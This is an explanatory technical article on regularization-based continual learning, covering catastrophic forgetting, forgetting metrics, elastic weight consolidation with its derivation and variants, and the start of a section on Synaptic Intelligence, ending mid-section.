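# Regularization-based continual learning (EWC, Synaptic Intelligence, Learning without Forgetting) and its poor transfer to generative models

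## Catastrophic forgetting and how it is measured

Continual learning is the branch of machine learning that studies how to train one model on a sequence of tasks without losing its ability on the earlier ones. Neural networks do this badly. A network that learns to tell cats from dogs and then trains only on pictures of cows and horses will usually lose most of its ability to tell cats from dogs. Researchers call this sharp loss catastrophic forgetting.

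Regularization-based methods are one family of remedies. They add a term to the loss that keeps the network close to its state after the old task. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) and Synaptic Intelligence (SI) keep the network's weights near their old values, while Learning without Forgetting (LwF) keeps its outputs near its old outputs. Researchers have mostly studied all three on classifiers, and the methods have worked much worse on generative models.

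### Why a new task damages an old one

Everything a network can do depends on its weights, often millions of numbers, and most of them take part in every task. Training on task B repeats one small step many times:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta \nabla L_B(\theta)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the weights, $L_B$ for the loss on task B and $\eta$ for the step size. No term in the rule refers to task A. *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* (van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi, 2024) explains that the steps adapt the weights to the new task and so probably move them away from the values that were best for the old one.

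How much damage a given move does depends on its direction. At the end of training on task A, the weights $\theta_A$ sit near a minimum of $L_A$, where the slope is close to zero. Nearby, the loss on task A is roughly

$$L_A(\theta) \approx L_A(\theta_A) + \tfrac{1}{2}(\theta - \theta_A)^\top H (\theta - \theta_A)$$

where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives, which records how sharply the loss curves. The first few steps therefore cost little, and the cost grows with the square of the distance. Along a flat direction the weights can travel a long way for free, while along a steep one a short move can ruin task A. Weight penalties rest on this picture, since they try to find the steep directions and discourage movement along them.

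In 1989 Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen trained a small network on addition problems containing a one, then on problems containing a two, and found that it could no longer answer the first set after one round of training on the second. Roger Ratcliff reported the same kind of forgetting in 1990, in networks that learned items in sequence for a recognition test. Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues had expected milder forgetting in 1986, when they guessed that the effects of many small weight changes on old tasks would mostly cancel out.

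The network forgets the first task because of the order of the training data, not because it lacks capacity. The same network learns both tasks when it sees their examples mixed together.

Freezing a network's weights prevents forgetting, but it also prevents the network from learning anything new. Most methods trade off stability, the ability to retain old skills, against plasticity, the ability to learn new ones.

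### Baselines and replay

Experiments usually compare a method with plain fine-tuning, which trains on each new task with no protection for the old ones, and with joint training, which trains on the data of all tasks together. *Three scenarios for continual learning* (van de Ven and Tolias, 2019) treats fine-tuning as a lower bound on performance and joint training as an upper bound, and most later work does the same.

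Continual learning exists as a field because joint training is often infeasible. Storing all the old data is expensive, and privacy rules may forbid keeping it (Guo, Zeng and colleagues, 2025, *Continual Learning for Generative AI*). Companies that do have the data tend to retrain the whole network from scratch periodically, which is very expensive.

Neither joint training nor plain fine-tuning is a strict bound on performance. In *CLoG*, a benchmark of continual learning for image generators, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) also trained a separate generator for each task. With generative adversarial networks, these separate models drew much better handwritten digits than a single jointly trained model. A method can also finish below plain fine-tuning if its protection against forgetting interferes with learning.

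Replay is the main alternative to the regularization-based methods. While training on a new task, it adds the loss on examples of old tasks to the loss on the new data. The examples can come from a small store of real data or from a generative model that imitates the old data. A modest number may be enough, because keeping an ability usually takes less training than acquiring it.

Replaying generated examples can also degrade a model. In *Continual Diffusion*, Smith, Hsu and colleagues (2023) taught the text-to-image model Stable Diffusion the faces of ten celebrities, one after another. When they replayed the model's own pictures of earlier faces, it trained on the small flaws in those pictures, and by the end its output had collapsed. Regularization-based methods avoid both problems because they need neither stored old data nor a generator to imitate it.

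### Three test settings for classifiers

Two papers can test the same method on the same data and still report very different results, because the network has to solve different problems at test time. *Three types of incremental learning* (van de Ven, Tuytelaars and Tolias, 2022) sorts these problems into three settings, using split MNIST as its running example. Split MNIST divides MNIST, a collection of small grey images of handwritten digits, into five tasks of two digits each, which the network learns in turn.

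In task-incremental learning, the network receives the task label along with each test image, so it only has to distinguish the classes within that task, such as the digits 0 and 1. It can therefore have separate output units for each task. Training a separate network for each task would eliminate forgetting, so the challenge is to use what the tasks have in common.

In domain-incremental learning, the network is not told which task an input comes from, but every task uses the same labels. On split MNIST, the network might classify each digit as even or odd, whichever pair it comes from. An everyday example is learning to drive in different kinds of weather.

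Class-incremental learning, the hardest of the three settings, requires the network to choose among all the classes it has seen so far, which by the end of split MNIST means all ten digits. The network may never train on a 1 and a 2 in the same task, yet it must tell them apart. Plain fine-tuning scores about 20%, which is what a network gets if it classifies the last two digits correctly and the other eight incorrectly. EWC and SI in particular do far better when the task is given at test time.

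These settings do not carry over neatly to image generators. A generator resembles the task-incremental case in one respect, because the user's label or written prompt specifies what to draw. This does not necessarily make it easy to protect from forgetting, since a generator normally has no separate output layer for each task and must produce a whole image. Zhang and colleagues point out that the space of images is far larger than a short list of labels.

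### Diffusion models and LoRA

A diffusion model is a generator that learns to remove noise. Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, set out the version on which much later work builds. Training takes a clean image $x_0$, picks a random timestep $t$ between 1 and $T$ (they used $T = 1000$), and mixes in random Gaussian noise $\epsilon$:

$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\, x_0 + \sqrt{1 - \bar\alpha_t}\, \epsilon$$

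The number $\bar\alpha_t$ follows a fixed schedule and falls from almost 1 to almost 0 as $t$ rises. At timestep 1 the image is all but untouched. At timestep 1000, on their schedule, the factor in front of the image is about 0.006, so late timesteps are mostly noise. The network $\epsilon_\theta$ receives the noisy image and the timestep and predicts the noise, and the loss is the average squared error of that prediction:

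$$L = \mathbb{E}_{t, x_0, \epsilon}\left[\, \lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x_t, t) \rVert^2 \,\right]$$

A network could equally well predict the clean image. The monograph *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) shows that the two forms are mathematically equivalent, because the noising formula converts one into the other.

To make a new image, the model starts from pure noise at timestep $T$. It estimates the noise, removes a portion of it, adds back a little new noise, and repeats this down to timestep 1. The model uses the same weights at every noise level and takes the timestep as an input. Most practical models also take a condition $c$, so the prediction becomes $\epsilon_\theta(x_t, t, c)$. In a label-conditioned model, $c$ is the index of a class such as "truck". In a text-conditioned model like Stable Diffusion, a separate text encoder turns the prompt into a list of features,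 and the network's cross-attention layers weight these features by their relevance to each part of the image. A new task for a diffusion model can therefore be a new set of labelled classes or a new word for a particular person or object.

People who adapt large models often change only a small part of them, most commonly through low-rank adaptation, which *LoRA* (2021) introduced for language models. The method keeps each original weight matrix $W_0$ fixed and adds the product of two thin matrices, so the layer uses $W_0 + BA$. If $W_0$ is 768 by 768, it holds about 590,000 numbers. With a rank of 16, $B$ is 768 by 16 and $A$ is 16 by 768, and together they hold about 25,000. The usual procedure, as *BaLoRA* (2026) describes it, starts $B$ at zero so that the adapter changes nothing at first, and adds $BA$ to $W_0$ after training so that the model runs no slower. LoRA can still forget even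 though $W_0$ is fixed, because the sum the model uses drifts if adapters accumulate task after task. Smith and colleagues found heavy forgetting when they trained LoRA this way. A separate adapter for each task avoids the drift, but then no single model can draw two of the learned people in one picture.

### Scoring what is lost

For a classifier, the raw material is a table of test accuracies. Write $a_{t,k}$ for the accuracy on task $k$ after the network has trained on tasks 1 to $t$, with $T$ tasks in all (the same letter that marks the last timestep in a diffusion model). Two numbers then matter most:

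$$A = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T} a_{T,k} \qquad\qquad F = \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{k=1}^{T-1}\left(a_{k,k} - a_{T,k}\right)$$

$A$ is the average accuracy on all tasks at the end of the sequence. $F$, the forgetting score, is the average drop in accuracy on the old tasks from just after the network learned each one to the end of the sequence. Some papers instead measure the drop from the network's best accuracy on each task. Others report backward transfer, which is $F$ with the sign reversed. A negative $F$ means that learning later tasks improved accuracy on earlier ones, which is rare.

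An image generator has no accuracy, so researchers need another number for each task. The most common is the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues (2017), in *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule*, introduced. It passes real and generated images through Inception, an image classifier, and records the internal features of each image. It then summarizes each set of features by its mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$, and measures the gap between the real set ($r$) and the generated set ($g$):

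$$\mathrm{FID} = \lVert \mu_r - \mu_g \rVert^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\left(\Sigma_r + \Sigma_g - 2(\Sigma_r \Sigma_g)^{1/2}\right)$$

A lower FID is better, and zero means that the two summaries match exactly. FID values from different papers are hard to compare. For example, the same model from Ho and colleagues scored 3.17 against the training set and 5.24 against the test set.

FID itself is also open to doubt. Heusel and colleagues showed that it rises steadily as noise, blur or other damage to the images increases. But *M3-Score* (2026), a paper on grading generated radiology images, cites later work in which FID contradicted human judges and even improved under some distortions. Inception also learned its features from everyday photographs, so they may not suit other kinds of images. *CLUE* (2025) retrained Inception on endoscopy images before computing FID.

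The other common choice is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which also compares two sets of image features but does not reduce each set to a mean and a covariance. It uses a kernel $k$, a function that returns a high value for two similar images:

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2 = \mathbb{E}[k(x, x')] + \mathbb{E}[k(y, y')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(x, y)]$$

Here $x$ and $x'$ are real images, and $y$ and $y'$ are generated ones. If the two sets come from the same distribution, images resemble each other as much across the sets as within them, and the result is zero. MMD suits small collections, which have too few images to estimate a covariance matrix reliably. Smith and colleagues use MMD on features from CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions.

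Forgetting scores for generators come in two kinds, which measure slightly different things. Zhang and colleagues replace accuracy with FID in the formula for $F$ and switch the sign because lower FID is better, so their score is the rise in FID on an old task. Smith and colleagues compute the MMD between the images the model generated of a face just after learning it and those it generates of that face at the end of training. Because this score uses no real images, it measures how much the model's output changed and would count an improvement as forgetting.

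Whichever score a paper uses, forgetting means little without the final quality beside it. For the first kind of score the link is exact. The definitions above give

$$A = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T} a_{k,k} - \frac{T-1}{T}F$$

so the final average is the level the network reached on each task when it learned it, minus (roughly) what it then forgot. If $F$ is zero, the network has kept whatever it learned, which may be almost nothing. Nor is the average enough by itself. van de Ven and colleagues give the example of a network that scores 0% on the first task and 100% on the second, and another that scores 100% and then 0%. Both average 50%. The first forgot everything, and the second never learned the new task, yet its forgetting score is a perfect zero.

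Some real methods come close to that second case. Textual Inversion teaches an image generator a new word and leaves the rest of the model frozen, so its forgetting in the ten-face experiment was exactly zero. The frozen model could not capture individual faces well, and its final MMD was 2.98 (the paper multiplies its values by 1,000, and lower is better), against 2.04 for the method that Smith and colleagues proposed, which did forget a little. Textual Inversion still finished ahead of the methods that forgot heavily. Rigidity did more harm when Zhang and colleagues applied Memory Aware Synapses (MAS), a weight penalty related to EWC, to diffusion models that learned groups of flowers and cars in sequence. MAS showed almost no forgetting, but its final images were much worse than those from plain fine-tuning.

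## Elastic weight consolidation: a penalty weighted by Fisher information

Near the optimum for task A, the loss on A rises steeply along some weights and hardly at all along others. EWC estimates this steepness for each weight before task A's data is discarded, then trains on task B with a penalty for changing each weight in proportion to its steepness. The estimate comes from the Fisher information, which measures how fast a model's predictions change as its weights move. *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (Kirkpatrick, Pascanu et al., 2016) introduced the method, which was partly inspired by neuroscience. When a mouse learns a skill, some of its synapses grow and stay enlarged while it learns other things, and erasing those synapses makes the mouse lose the skill.

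While the network trains on task B, EWC minimizes

$$L(\theta) = L_B(\theta) + \tfrac{1}{2} \sum_i \lambda F_i\, (\theta_i - \theta_{A,i})^2$$

Here $\theta_{A,i}$ is the value of weight $i$ at the end of task A, $F_i$ is its Fisher value, used as a measure of importance, and $\lambda$ is the penalty strength. The penalty acts like a spring that ties each weight to its old value, and the spring is stiffer for weights that mattered more to task A (hence "elastic"). The method stores two numbers per weight, the old value and the importance, and doesn't need task A's data.

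### From Bayes' rule to the penalty

The derivation treats training as inference: the weights are an unknown quantity and the data are evidence about them. For a dataset $D$, Bayes' rule gives

$$\log p(\theta \mid D) = \log p(D \mid \theta) + \log p(\theta) - \log p(D)$$

The first term on the right is the log-likelihood of the data. For a classifier with cross-entropy loss, it is the negative of the summed loss. The second term is the log of the prior, which expresses beliefs about the weights before seeing any data. The third does not contain $\theta$, so it does not affect which weights are best.

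Now split the data into $D_A$ and $D_B$, and assume that the two parts are independent once the weights are fixed. Applying the rule a second time, with $D_A$ already known, gives

$$\log p(\theta \mid D_A, D_B) = \log p(D_B \mid \theta) + \log p(\theta \mid D_A) - \log p(D_B \mid D_A)$$

The posterior from task A now sits where the prior was. All the information that $D_A$ holds about the weights is in that middle term, so anyone who could store it exactly could delete $D_A$ and lose nothing. (The original paper writes the last term as $\log p(D_B)$. Huszár (2017), in *On Quadratic Penalties in Elastic Weight Consolidation*, corrects the slip, which is harmless because the term is constant in $\theta$.)

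The exact posterior over hundreds of thousands of weights is too large to store, so EWC replaces it with a Gaussian, a step called the Laplace approximation. Training on task A ended at the peak of the posterior, so the quadratic approximation of the old loss from the previous section also applies to $-\log p(\theta \mid D_A)$. A distribution whose logarithm is quadratic is a Gaussian, here with mean $\theta_A$ and precision (inverse covariance) equal to the matrix of second derivatives $H$. High precision in some direction means that task A's data tightly constrain the weights in that direction.

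Computing $H$ directly is expensive, and EWC makes two further approximations. It substitutes the Fisher information matrix $F$, through

$$H \approx N_A F + H_{\text{prior}}$$

where $N_A$ is the number of examples in task A and $H_{\text{prior}}$ is the curvature of the original prior. Huszár keeps the prior's contribution, which amounts to ordinary weight decay, while EWC drops it. EWC then uses the diagonal approximation, which sets every entry of $F$ off the diagonal to zero. This saves an enormous amount of memory. One of the networks that Kirkpatrick and colleagues trained on handwritten digits had two hidden layers of 400 units and about 478,000 weights, so its full Fisher matrix would have about 229 billion entries. The diagonal has 478,000.

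Substituting these into the second Bayes equation and reversing the sign gives the EWC loss, but with $N_A$ in place of $\lambda$. Kirkpatrick and colleagues replaced $N_A$ with a free parameter. Huszár explains that this helps because, with finite data, the Laplace approximation tends to make the posterior too narrow and the penalty too strong. If $L_B$ is an average over $N_B$ examples, as it usually is, the theoretical value of $\lambda$ is $N_A / N_B$, or 1 for two tasks of equal size. Researchers rarely use that value and tune $\lambda$ instead.

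The method also needs task B to have a good solution close to $\theta_A$. Kirkpatrick and colleagues argue that one probably exists, because a network with far more weights than it needs can reach the same performance with many different settings, but this does not guarantee a nearby solution. If every good solution for task B lies far away, a high $\lambda$ keeps the network from reaching any of them, and a low $\lambda$ lets the weights move far from $\theta_A$, where the quadratic penalty no longer approximates task A's loss.

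### Why the Fisher information can replace the curvature

The Fisher information matrix is the average outer product of the gradients of the log-likelihood:

$$F = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D_A}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_{\theta_A}(y \mid x)} \left[ \nabla \log p_\theta(y \mid x)\, \nabla \log p_\theta(y \mid x)^\top \right]$$

with the gradients taken at $\theta_A$. The inputs $x$ come from task A, but the labels $y$ come from the network's own predictions and not from the dataset. This detail is what connects $F$ to the curvature. Differentiating $\log p$ twice gives

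$$\nabla^2 \log p = \frac{\nabla^2 p}{p} - \nabla \log p\, \nabla \log p^\top$$

To average over labels, we multiply by $p$ and sum over $y$. The first term becomes $\nabla^2 \sum_y p$, the second derivative of the constant 1, which is zero. The average curvature of $-\log p$ therefore equals $F$. With the dataset's real labels, the equality is only approximate, and the approximation is good when the network's predictions closely match those labels.

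Two other properties make $F$ convenient. It needs only first derivatives, which backpropagation supplies cheaply even for large models. It also has no negative values on its diagonal. A negative importance would be a disaster in a penalty, because the loss would then fall without limit as the weight moved away. On the diagonal, the importance of weight $i$ is just an average of squared derivatives:

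$$F_i = \mathbb{E}_{x}\, \mathbb{E}_{y} \left[ \left( \frac{\partial \log p_\theta(y \mid x)}{\partial \theta_i} \right)^2 \right]$$

### A worked example with two weights

Take a model with two weights. Task A's optimum is $(1, 1)$ and its Fisher values are 10 and 0.1, so the first weight matters a hundred times as much as the second. Suppose that the quadratic description of task A is exact:

$$L_A = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[ 10\,(\theta_1 - 1)^2 + 0.1\,(\theta_2 - 1)^2 \right] \qquad L_B = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[ (\theta_1 - 3)^2 + (\theta_2 - 3)^2 \right]$$

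Task B's loss is half the squared distance to $(3, 3)$. Because the penalty has no cross terms, each weight has its own minimum. Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$(\theta_i - 3) + \lambda F_i (\theta_i - 1) = 0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad \theta_i = \frac{3 + \lambda F_i}{1 + \lambda F_i}$$

With $\lambda = 1$, the important first weight hardly moves, ending at $13/11 \approx 1.18$, while the unimportant second weight ends at $3.1/1.1 \approx 2.82$, close to task B's optimum.

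| Training on task B | Final weights | Loss on A | Loss on B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | (3.00, 3.00) | 20.20 | 0.00 |
| EWC, λ = 0.1 | (2.00, 2.98) | 5.20 | 0.50 |
| EWC, λ = 1 | (1.18, 2.82) | 0.33 | 1.67 |
| EWC, λ = 10 | (1.02, 2.00) | 0.05 | 2.46 |
| Equal penalty of 5.05 on both weights | (1.33, 1.33) | 0.55 | 2.79 |

The equal penalty has the same average stiffness as EWC at $\lambda = 1$ but does worse on both tasks, because it lets the important weight move too far and holds back a weight that matters little for task A. Stiffening the equal penalty until it matched EWC's loss of 0.33 on task A would raise the loss on task B to 3.04.

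At $\lambda = 1$, EWC finds exactly the same weights as joint training, because the penalty in this example is task A's loss. In the other rows, a lower $\lambda$ improves performance on task B but worsens it on task A, and a higher $\lambda$ does the reverse.

This example favors EWC because the two weights do not interact. Suppose instead that task A depends only on their sum, with $L_A = 5(\theta_1 + \theta_2 - 2)^2$. The network can then raise one weight and lower the other by the same amount without changing $L_A$. The full matrix of second derivatives, whose four entries are all 10, captures this. The diagonal alone, 10 and 10, makes both weights look important.

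If task B's optimum is $(3, -1)$, the weights still sum to 2, so that setting solves both tasks perfectly. But EWC with $\lambda = 1$ stops at $(1.18, 0.82)$, and task B's loss falls only from 4 to 3.31. The diagonal approximation can also underestimate the increase in task A's loss. Moving both weights up to $(3, 3)$ raises task A's loss by 80, but the diagonal estimate is 40. With $n$ weights that act together like this, the estimate is too low by a factor of $n$. The same approximation causes problems in diffusion models, which a later section covers.

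### Shuffled digits and Atari games

Kirkpatrick and colleagues first tested EWC on permuted MNIST, in which each task applies its own fixed random shuffle to the pixels of every digit image. The shuffled images look like noise to a person, but a fully connected network has no built-in information about which pixels are neighbours, so every shuffle is as hard to learn as the original. All tasks use the same ten labels, which makes this a domain-incremental test.

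The first experiment trained a network on three shuffles in turn, with 20 passes through the data for each. With plain gradient descent, the network forgot the first task as soon as it moved to the second, and forgot more with every further task. With an equal penalty on every weight (L2 regularization), it forgot much less of the first task but could not learn the second properly. With EWC, it learned the new tasks and kept the old ones. This is the same pattern as in the table above, but in a network with hundreds of thousands of weights.

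A second experiment compared EWC with dropout, which switches off random units during training, on longer sequences. Earlier researchers had used dropout to reduce forgetting, with reasonable results on at most two shuffles. To give it a fair chance, Kirkpatrick and colleagues tried 50 random combinations of settings and stopped training on a task when the validation error over all shuffles so far kept rising. (This rule requires data from old tasks, so it could not be used if that data had really been discarded.) Dropout still broke down as the sequence grew, while the error rate with EWC rose only modestly.

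They also measured the overlap between the Fisher matrices of two tasks to see whether EWC sets aside separate weights for each task or reuses the same ones. The measure is based on the Fréchet distance, which FID also uses. An overlap of 1 means that both tasks depend on the same weights in the same proportions, and 0 means that they share none. When the tasks differed only by a shuffled patch of 8 by 8 pixels in the middle of the image, they shared weights throughout the network. When the shuffle covered 26 by 26 pixels, nearly the whole image, the early layers overlapped much less, but the layers close to the output were still shared. Permuted MNIST is therefore a fairly easy test, because a new shuffle mainly requires new weights near the input and many of the later weights can stay the same.

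In the harder Atari experiments, the agent was a deep Q-network (DQN), which learns from the screen and the score how valuable each possible action is. For each run, Kirkpatrick and colleagues drew ten games from a pool of 19 that a separate DQN could learn to play at human level. The agent played them in random order, for long stretches, and sometimes returned to earlier games. They scaled each score so that 0 meant random play and 1 meant human level, and capped it at 1, so the maximum total was 10.

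Without EWC, the agent never learned to play more than one game and its total score stayed below one, whereas with EWC it learned several. The scores diverged once the agents began to replay games that the penalty had been protecting. Even with EWC, the total score was lower than that of ten separate DQNs, one for each game.

Besides the EWC penalty, the Atari agent had about four times as many parameters as a standard DQN. Each layer had a small set of biases and scaling factors for each game, which later games could not overwrite. The agent also kept a separate short-term store of recent play for each game and used a module to infer which game it was playing. Telling the agent which game it was playing improved its total score only modestly. The penalty for each game had a strength of 400 and began only after the agent had seen 20 million frames of that game. The Atari result is good evidence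 that EWC can work inside a system built for sequential learning, but weaker evidence about the penalty alone.

To see how well the Fisher values identify the important weights, Kirkpatrick and colleagues trained an agent on a single game, added random noise to its weights and watched the score. They compared three kinds of noise:

- equal noise on every weight;
- noise in inverse proportion to the Fisher values, which roughly mimics the changes EWC allows;
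- noise only in the directions that the Fisher matrix rates as having no effect on the output.

The agent withstood inverse-Fisher noise better than equal noise, whichever game it had learned, so the Fisher values do carry information about which weights matter. But noise in the supposedly harmless directions, which should have had no effect, did as much damage as the inverse-Fisher noise, so some of the weights that EWC leaves free to move are important.

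Kirkpatrick and colleagues suspected that the main limitation of their version was that it measures Fisher information at only one point, $\theta_A$. For example, if a unit is off for all of task A's inputs, its incoming weights have zero gradient and therefore zero Fisher value. A large enough change to those weights can switch the unit on and disturb everything downstream. Raising $\lambda$ does not help, because the penalty on those weights stays zero.

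### Three tasks or more

The derivation above covers two tasks. For a third, Kirkpatrick and colleagues proposed keeping the weights close to the solutions for both task A and task B, using either two penalties or one merged penalty, since the sum of two quadratics is also quadratic. Huszár objected that this extension does not follow from Bayes' rule.

His argument continues the recursion. Before task C, the term to approximate is $-\log p(\theta \mid D_A, D_B)$. With task A's data gone, the best available version of it is task B's loss plus the penalty for task A. The network has just minimized exactly that sum, and the minimum is $\theta_B$. A Taylor expansion around $\theta_B$ therefore has no linear term, and its curvature is the sum of the two curvatures. The loss for task C becomes

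$$L(\theta) = L_C(\theta) + \sum_i \frac{S_i}{2}\, (\theta_i - \theta_{B,i})^2 \qquad\qquad S_i = \lambda_B F_{B,i} + \lambda_A F_{A,i}$$

Here $S_i$ is the combined stiffness for weight $i$. The single penalty is centred on the latest weights. Training on task B already pulled $\theta_B$ towards $\theta_A$, so a second penalty around $\theta_A$ would count task A's data twice.

An example with a single weight shows the size of the error. Suppose the losses for tasks A, B and C have their minima at 1, 3 and 5, all with a curvature of 1, and every $\lambda$ is 1. Joint training on all three tasks ends at their average, 3. Sequential training with EWC ends task B at 2, halfway between 1 and 3. With Huszár's single penalty, centred on 2 with a strength of 2, task C ends at $(5 + 2 \times 2)/3 = 3$, the same as joint training. With separate penalties centred on 1 and 2, it ends at $(5 + 1 + 2)/3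 \approx 2.67$. This is an average of the three original minima with weights of 1.5 for task A, 0.5 for task B and 1 for task C, so separate penalties favour the task learned first.

Kirkpatrick and colleagues defended the penalty on its results in a published reply, *The elastic weight consolidation penalty is empirically valid*. Huszár himself noted that a higher $\lambda$ for later tasks can offset the bias, and that someone who tunes each $\lambda$ automatically may never notice it. The two positions are therefore compatible, since the original method can be useful with tuned strengths even though its derivation remains flawed.

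Storage is a more practical reason to prefer the single penalty. Separate penalties need two numbers per weight for every task, so ten tasks would take about 9.6 million numbers for the digit network with 478,000 weights. The single penalty needs about one million however many tasks there are. However, it doesn't allow a return to an old dataset, because that dataset's share of the penalty is no longer separate. Huszár derived corrected centres for separate penalties that do allow this. In the example, the corrected centre for task B is 3, the minimum of its own loss, rather than 2, where training stopped. With these centres, one can drop the penalty for a dataset and train on the data again as though for the first time.

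Most people now call the single-penalty version online EWC. The best-known form, which Schwarz and colleagues published in 2018, adds a decay factor $\gamma$ to the running sum of Fisher values:

$$\tilde F_t = \gamma\, \tilde F_{t-1} + F_t$$

With $\gamma = 1$ this is Huszár's sum for equal penalty strengths. The penalty coefficient on each weight can then only grow, so the network has less and less freedom to learn new tasks. A $\gamma$ below 1 weakens the penalties from older tasks, so the network gradually forgets them but can keep learning.

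The recursion also works with better approximations than a diagonal Gaussian. Ritter, Botev and Barber (2018), in *Online Structured Laplace Approximations for Overcoming Catastrophic Forgetting*, kept the interactions between weights in the same layer. For a layer with 400 inputs and 400 outputs, the full block of the Fisher matrix has 25.6 billion entries. They approximated each block by the Kronecker product of two smaller matrices, one for the layer's inputs and one for its outputs. For this layer, the two matrices have 320,000 entries in total, only twice as many as the diagonal. On a sequence of 50 permuted MNIST tasks, their method kept accuracy above 90%, well ahead of the diagonal methods.

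*Generalized Variational Continual Learning* lists online EWC and variational continual learning as the two popular approaches of this type. Variational continual learning addresses the other weakness, that curvature is measured at a single point. It fits a Gaussian to the posterior by optimization, so the fit takes account of a region around the old weights.

### Five ways to compute the Fisher values

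Kirkpatrick and colleagues did not describe in detail how they computed the Fisher values, and they released no official code. Other researchers wrote their own versions, which differ more than one might expect. *On the Computation of the Fisher Information in Continual Learning* (van de Ven, 2025) compares five of them. The Fisher information is defined with two averages, one over inputs and one over labels, and each shortcut for computing it simplifies one or both.

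The exact method computes a gradient for every possible label of every training example. It squares each gradient and weights it by the probability the network assigns to that label. The amount of computation grows with the number of classes, so one shortcut is to do the same calculation on a random subset of the examples, 500 in van de Ven's tests.

The **sampled-label** method draws one label for each example from the network's predictions and computes only the gradient for that label. This estimate is noisier but correct on average.

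The **empirical Fisher** uses the true label from the dataset instead of one sampled from the model's predictions. Supporters argue that a well-trained network's predictions are close to the true labels, so the substitution should make little difference, but researchers in optimization have warned against it for years.

The **batched** method squares the combined gradient for a whole batch of examples. Many implementations do this because PyTorch, which most researchers use, normally returns only the combined gradient. They include Avalanche and PyCIL, two popular continual-learning libraries, so van de Ven thinks this is probably the most common method in the field. The result can differ from the average of the squared per-example gradients, because gradients with opposite signs cancel before the squaring. For two examples with gradients of 3 and −3, the average square is 9, but the square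 of the average is 0.

He tested all five on split MNIST and on split CIFAR-10, which divides small colour photographs into five tasks of two classes each. Both tests were task-incremental, and he ran each experiment 30 times. The accuracies are for each method's best penalty strength.

| Fisher computation | Split MNIST accuracy | Split CIFAR-10 accuracy | Training time, split CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
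| Exact, all examples | 99.12% | 84.91% | 972 s |
| Exact, 500 examples | 98.93% | 84.57% | 668 s |
| Sampled label | 99.12% | 83.77% | 817 s |
| Empirical | 99.12% | 83.28% | 817 s |
| Batched (128 examples) | 99.11% | 83.38% | 667 s |
| No penalty | 85.41% | 69.53% | 627 s |

On split MNIST, the method of computing the Fisher information makes almost no difference to the best accuracy. On split CIFAR-10, the exact method leads the empirical one by 1.6 points, and van de Ven concludes that exact computation is substantially better. That may be a little strong, because the standard errors are about 0.7 points each, which makes the gap less than two standard errors of the difference if the runs are independent. The gap is also small compared with the roughly 14 points that any version of EWC gains over no penalty. The case for the 500-example shortcut is more convincing. It adds about 40 seconds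 to training without a penalty, while the full calculation adds 345 seconds, and it reaches almost the same accuracy.

The clearer result is that, on split MNIST, the batched method needed a $\lambda$ orders of magnitude larger than the exact method. Near an optimum, where the average gradient is close to zero, the squared average gradient of a batch of $b$ examples is about $1/b$ of the average squared gradient. With 128 examples per batch, the penalty is about 128 times too weak, which accounts for much of the difference in $\lambda$. Because a larger $\lambda$ corrects for this, it would also explain why the batched and empirical methods reach nearly the same best accuracy. A $\lambda$ copied from another paper can therefore be wrong by a factor of a hundred or more, making EWC look like a failure when only its strength is off. Van de Ven advises researchers to report how they compute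 the Fisher values and not to reuse a $\lambda$ from other work.

The empirical Fisher also gives too little weight to examples the network has learned well, and this problem gets worse as the network improves. Suppose a two-class network gives the correct class a probability of 0.99. The derivative of the log-probability of the true label with respect to the correct class's raw score is 0.01, so the empirical Fisher uses its square, 0.0001. The exact Fisher also includes the wrong label, which has a probability of 0.01 but a squared derivative of about 0.98, and the total comes to 0.0099. If the probability of the correct class is 0.6 instead, the empirical value is 0.16 and the exact value is 0.24. The doubtful example therefore counts 24 times as much as the confident one in the exact Fisher, but 1,600 times as much in the empirical Fisher. As a result, well-learned examples barely affect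 the empirical penalty, though later training can still make the network forget them.

One response is to make the network less confident while measuring importance. *Improving Weight Regularization Continual Learning Baselines*, a web page by Trenton Bricken, describes a coefficient in the cross-entropy loss that does this and reports gains of 43% for EWC and 15% for SI at the best setting.

Wiest (2026), in *Improved Elastic Weight Consolidation as an Optimization Constraint for Continual Learning*, traces the problem to what the empirical Fisher actually protects. If the weights move by $\delta$, the loss on old example $i$ changes by about $g_i^\top \delta$, where $g_i$ is the gradient for that example. Squaring these changes and averaging them gives

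$$\frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} (g_i^\top \delta)^2 = \delta^\top \left( \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} g_i g_i^\top \right) \delta$$

and the matrix in brackets is the empirical Fisher. EWC in this form penalizes any change in the loss on each old example, to first order. This gives the empirical Fisher a justification of its own, with no appeal to curvature. It also accounts for the neglect of confident examples, whose loss is so flat that a small step hardly changes it.

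Wiest's remedy divides each example's contribution by the squared length of its loss gradient at the network's output. In the two-class case, the confident example and the doubtful one then both contribute 0.5. On ImageNet-R, a set of paintings, cartoons and other renditions of everyday objects, this change alone raised accuracy by 2.00 percentage points over EWC (95% confidence interval 0.93 to 3.07).

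## Synaptic Intelligence: importance measured along the training path

EWC computes importance once, at the final weights for a task, while SI accumulates it during training. In *Continual Learning Through Synaptic Intelligence*, Zenke, Poole and Ganguli (2017) proposed estimating how much each weight contributed to the fall in loss, then penalizing later changes to the weights that contributed most. The name refers to biological synapses, which have complicated internal chemistry, whereas a weight in a neural network is a single number. SI also stores each weight's value at the end of the last task and a running estimate of its contribution.

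### Dividing the fall in loss among the weights

When the weights change by a small amount $\delta$, the loss changes by about

$$L(\theta + \delta) - L(\theta) \approx \sum_k g_k\, \delta_k$$

where $g_k$ is the slope of the loss with respect to weight $k$. The sum has one term per weight. A weight with a slope of −2 that moves up by 0.1, for example, lowers the loss by about 0.2.

Adding up these changes along the whole training path gives an integral, which also splits by weight:

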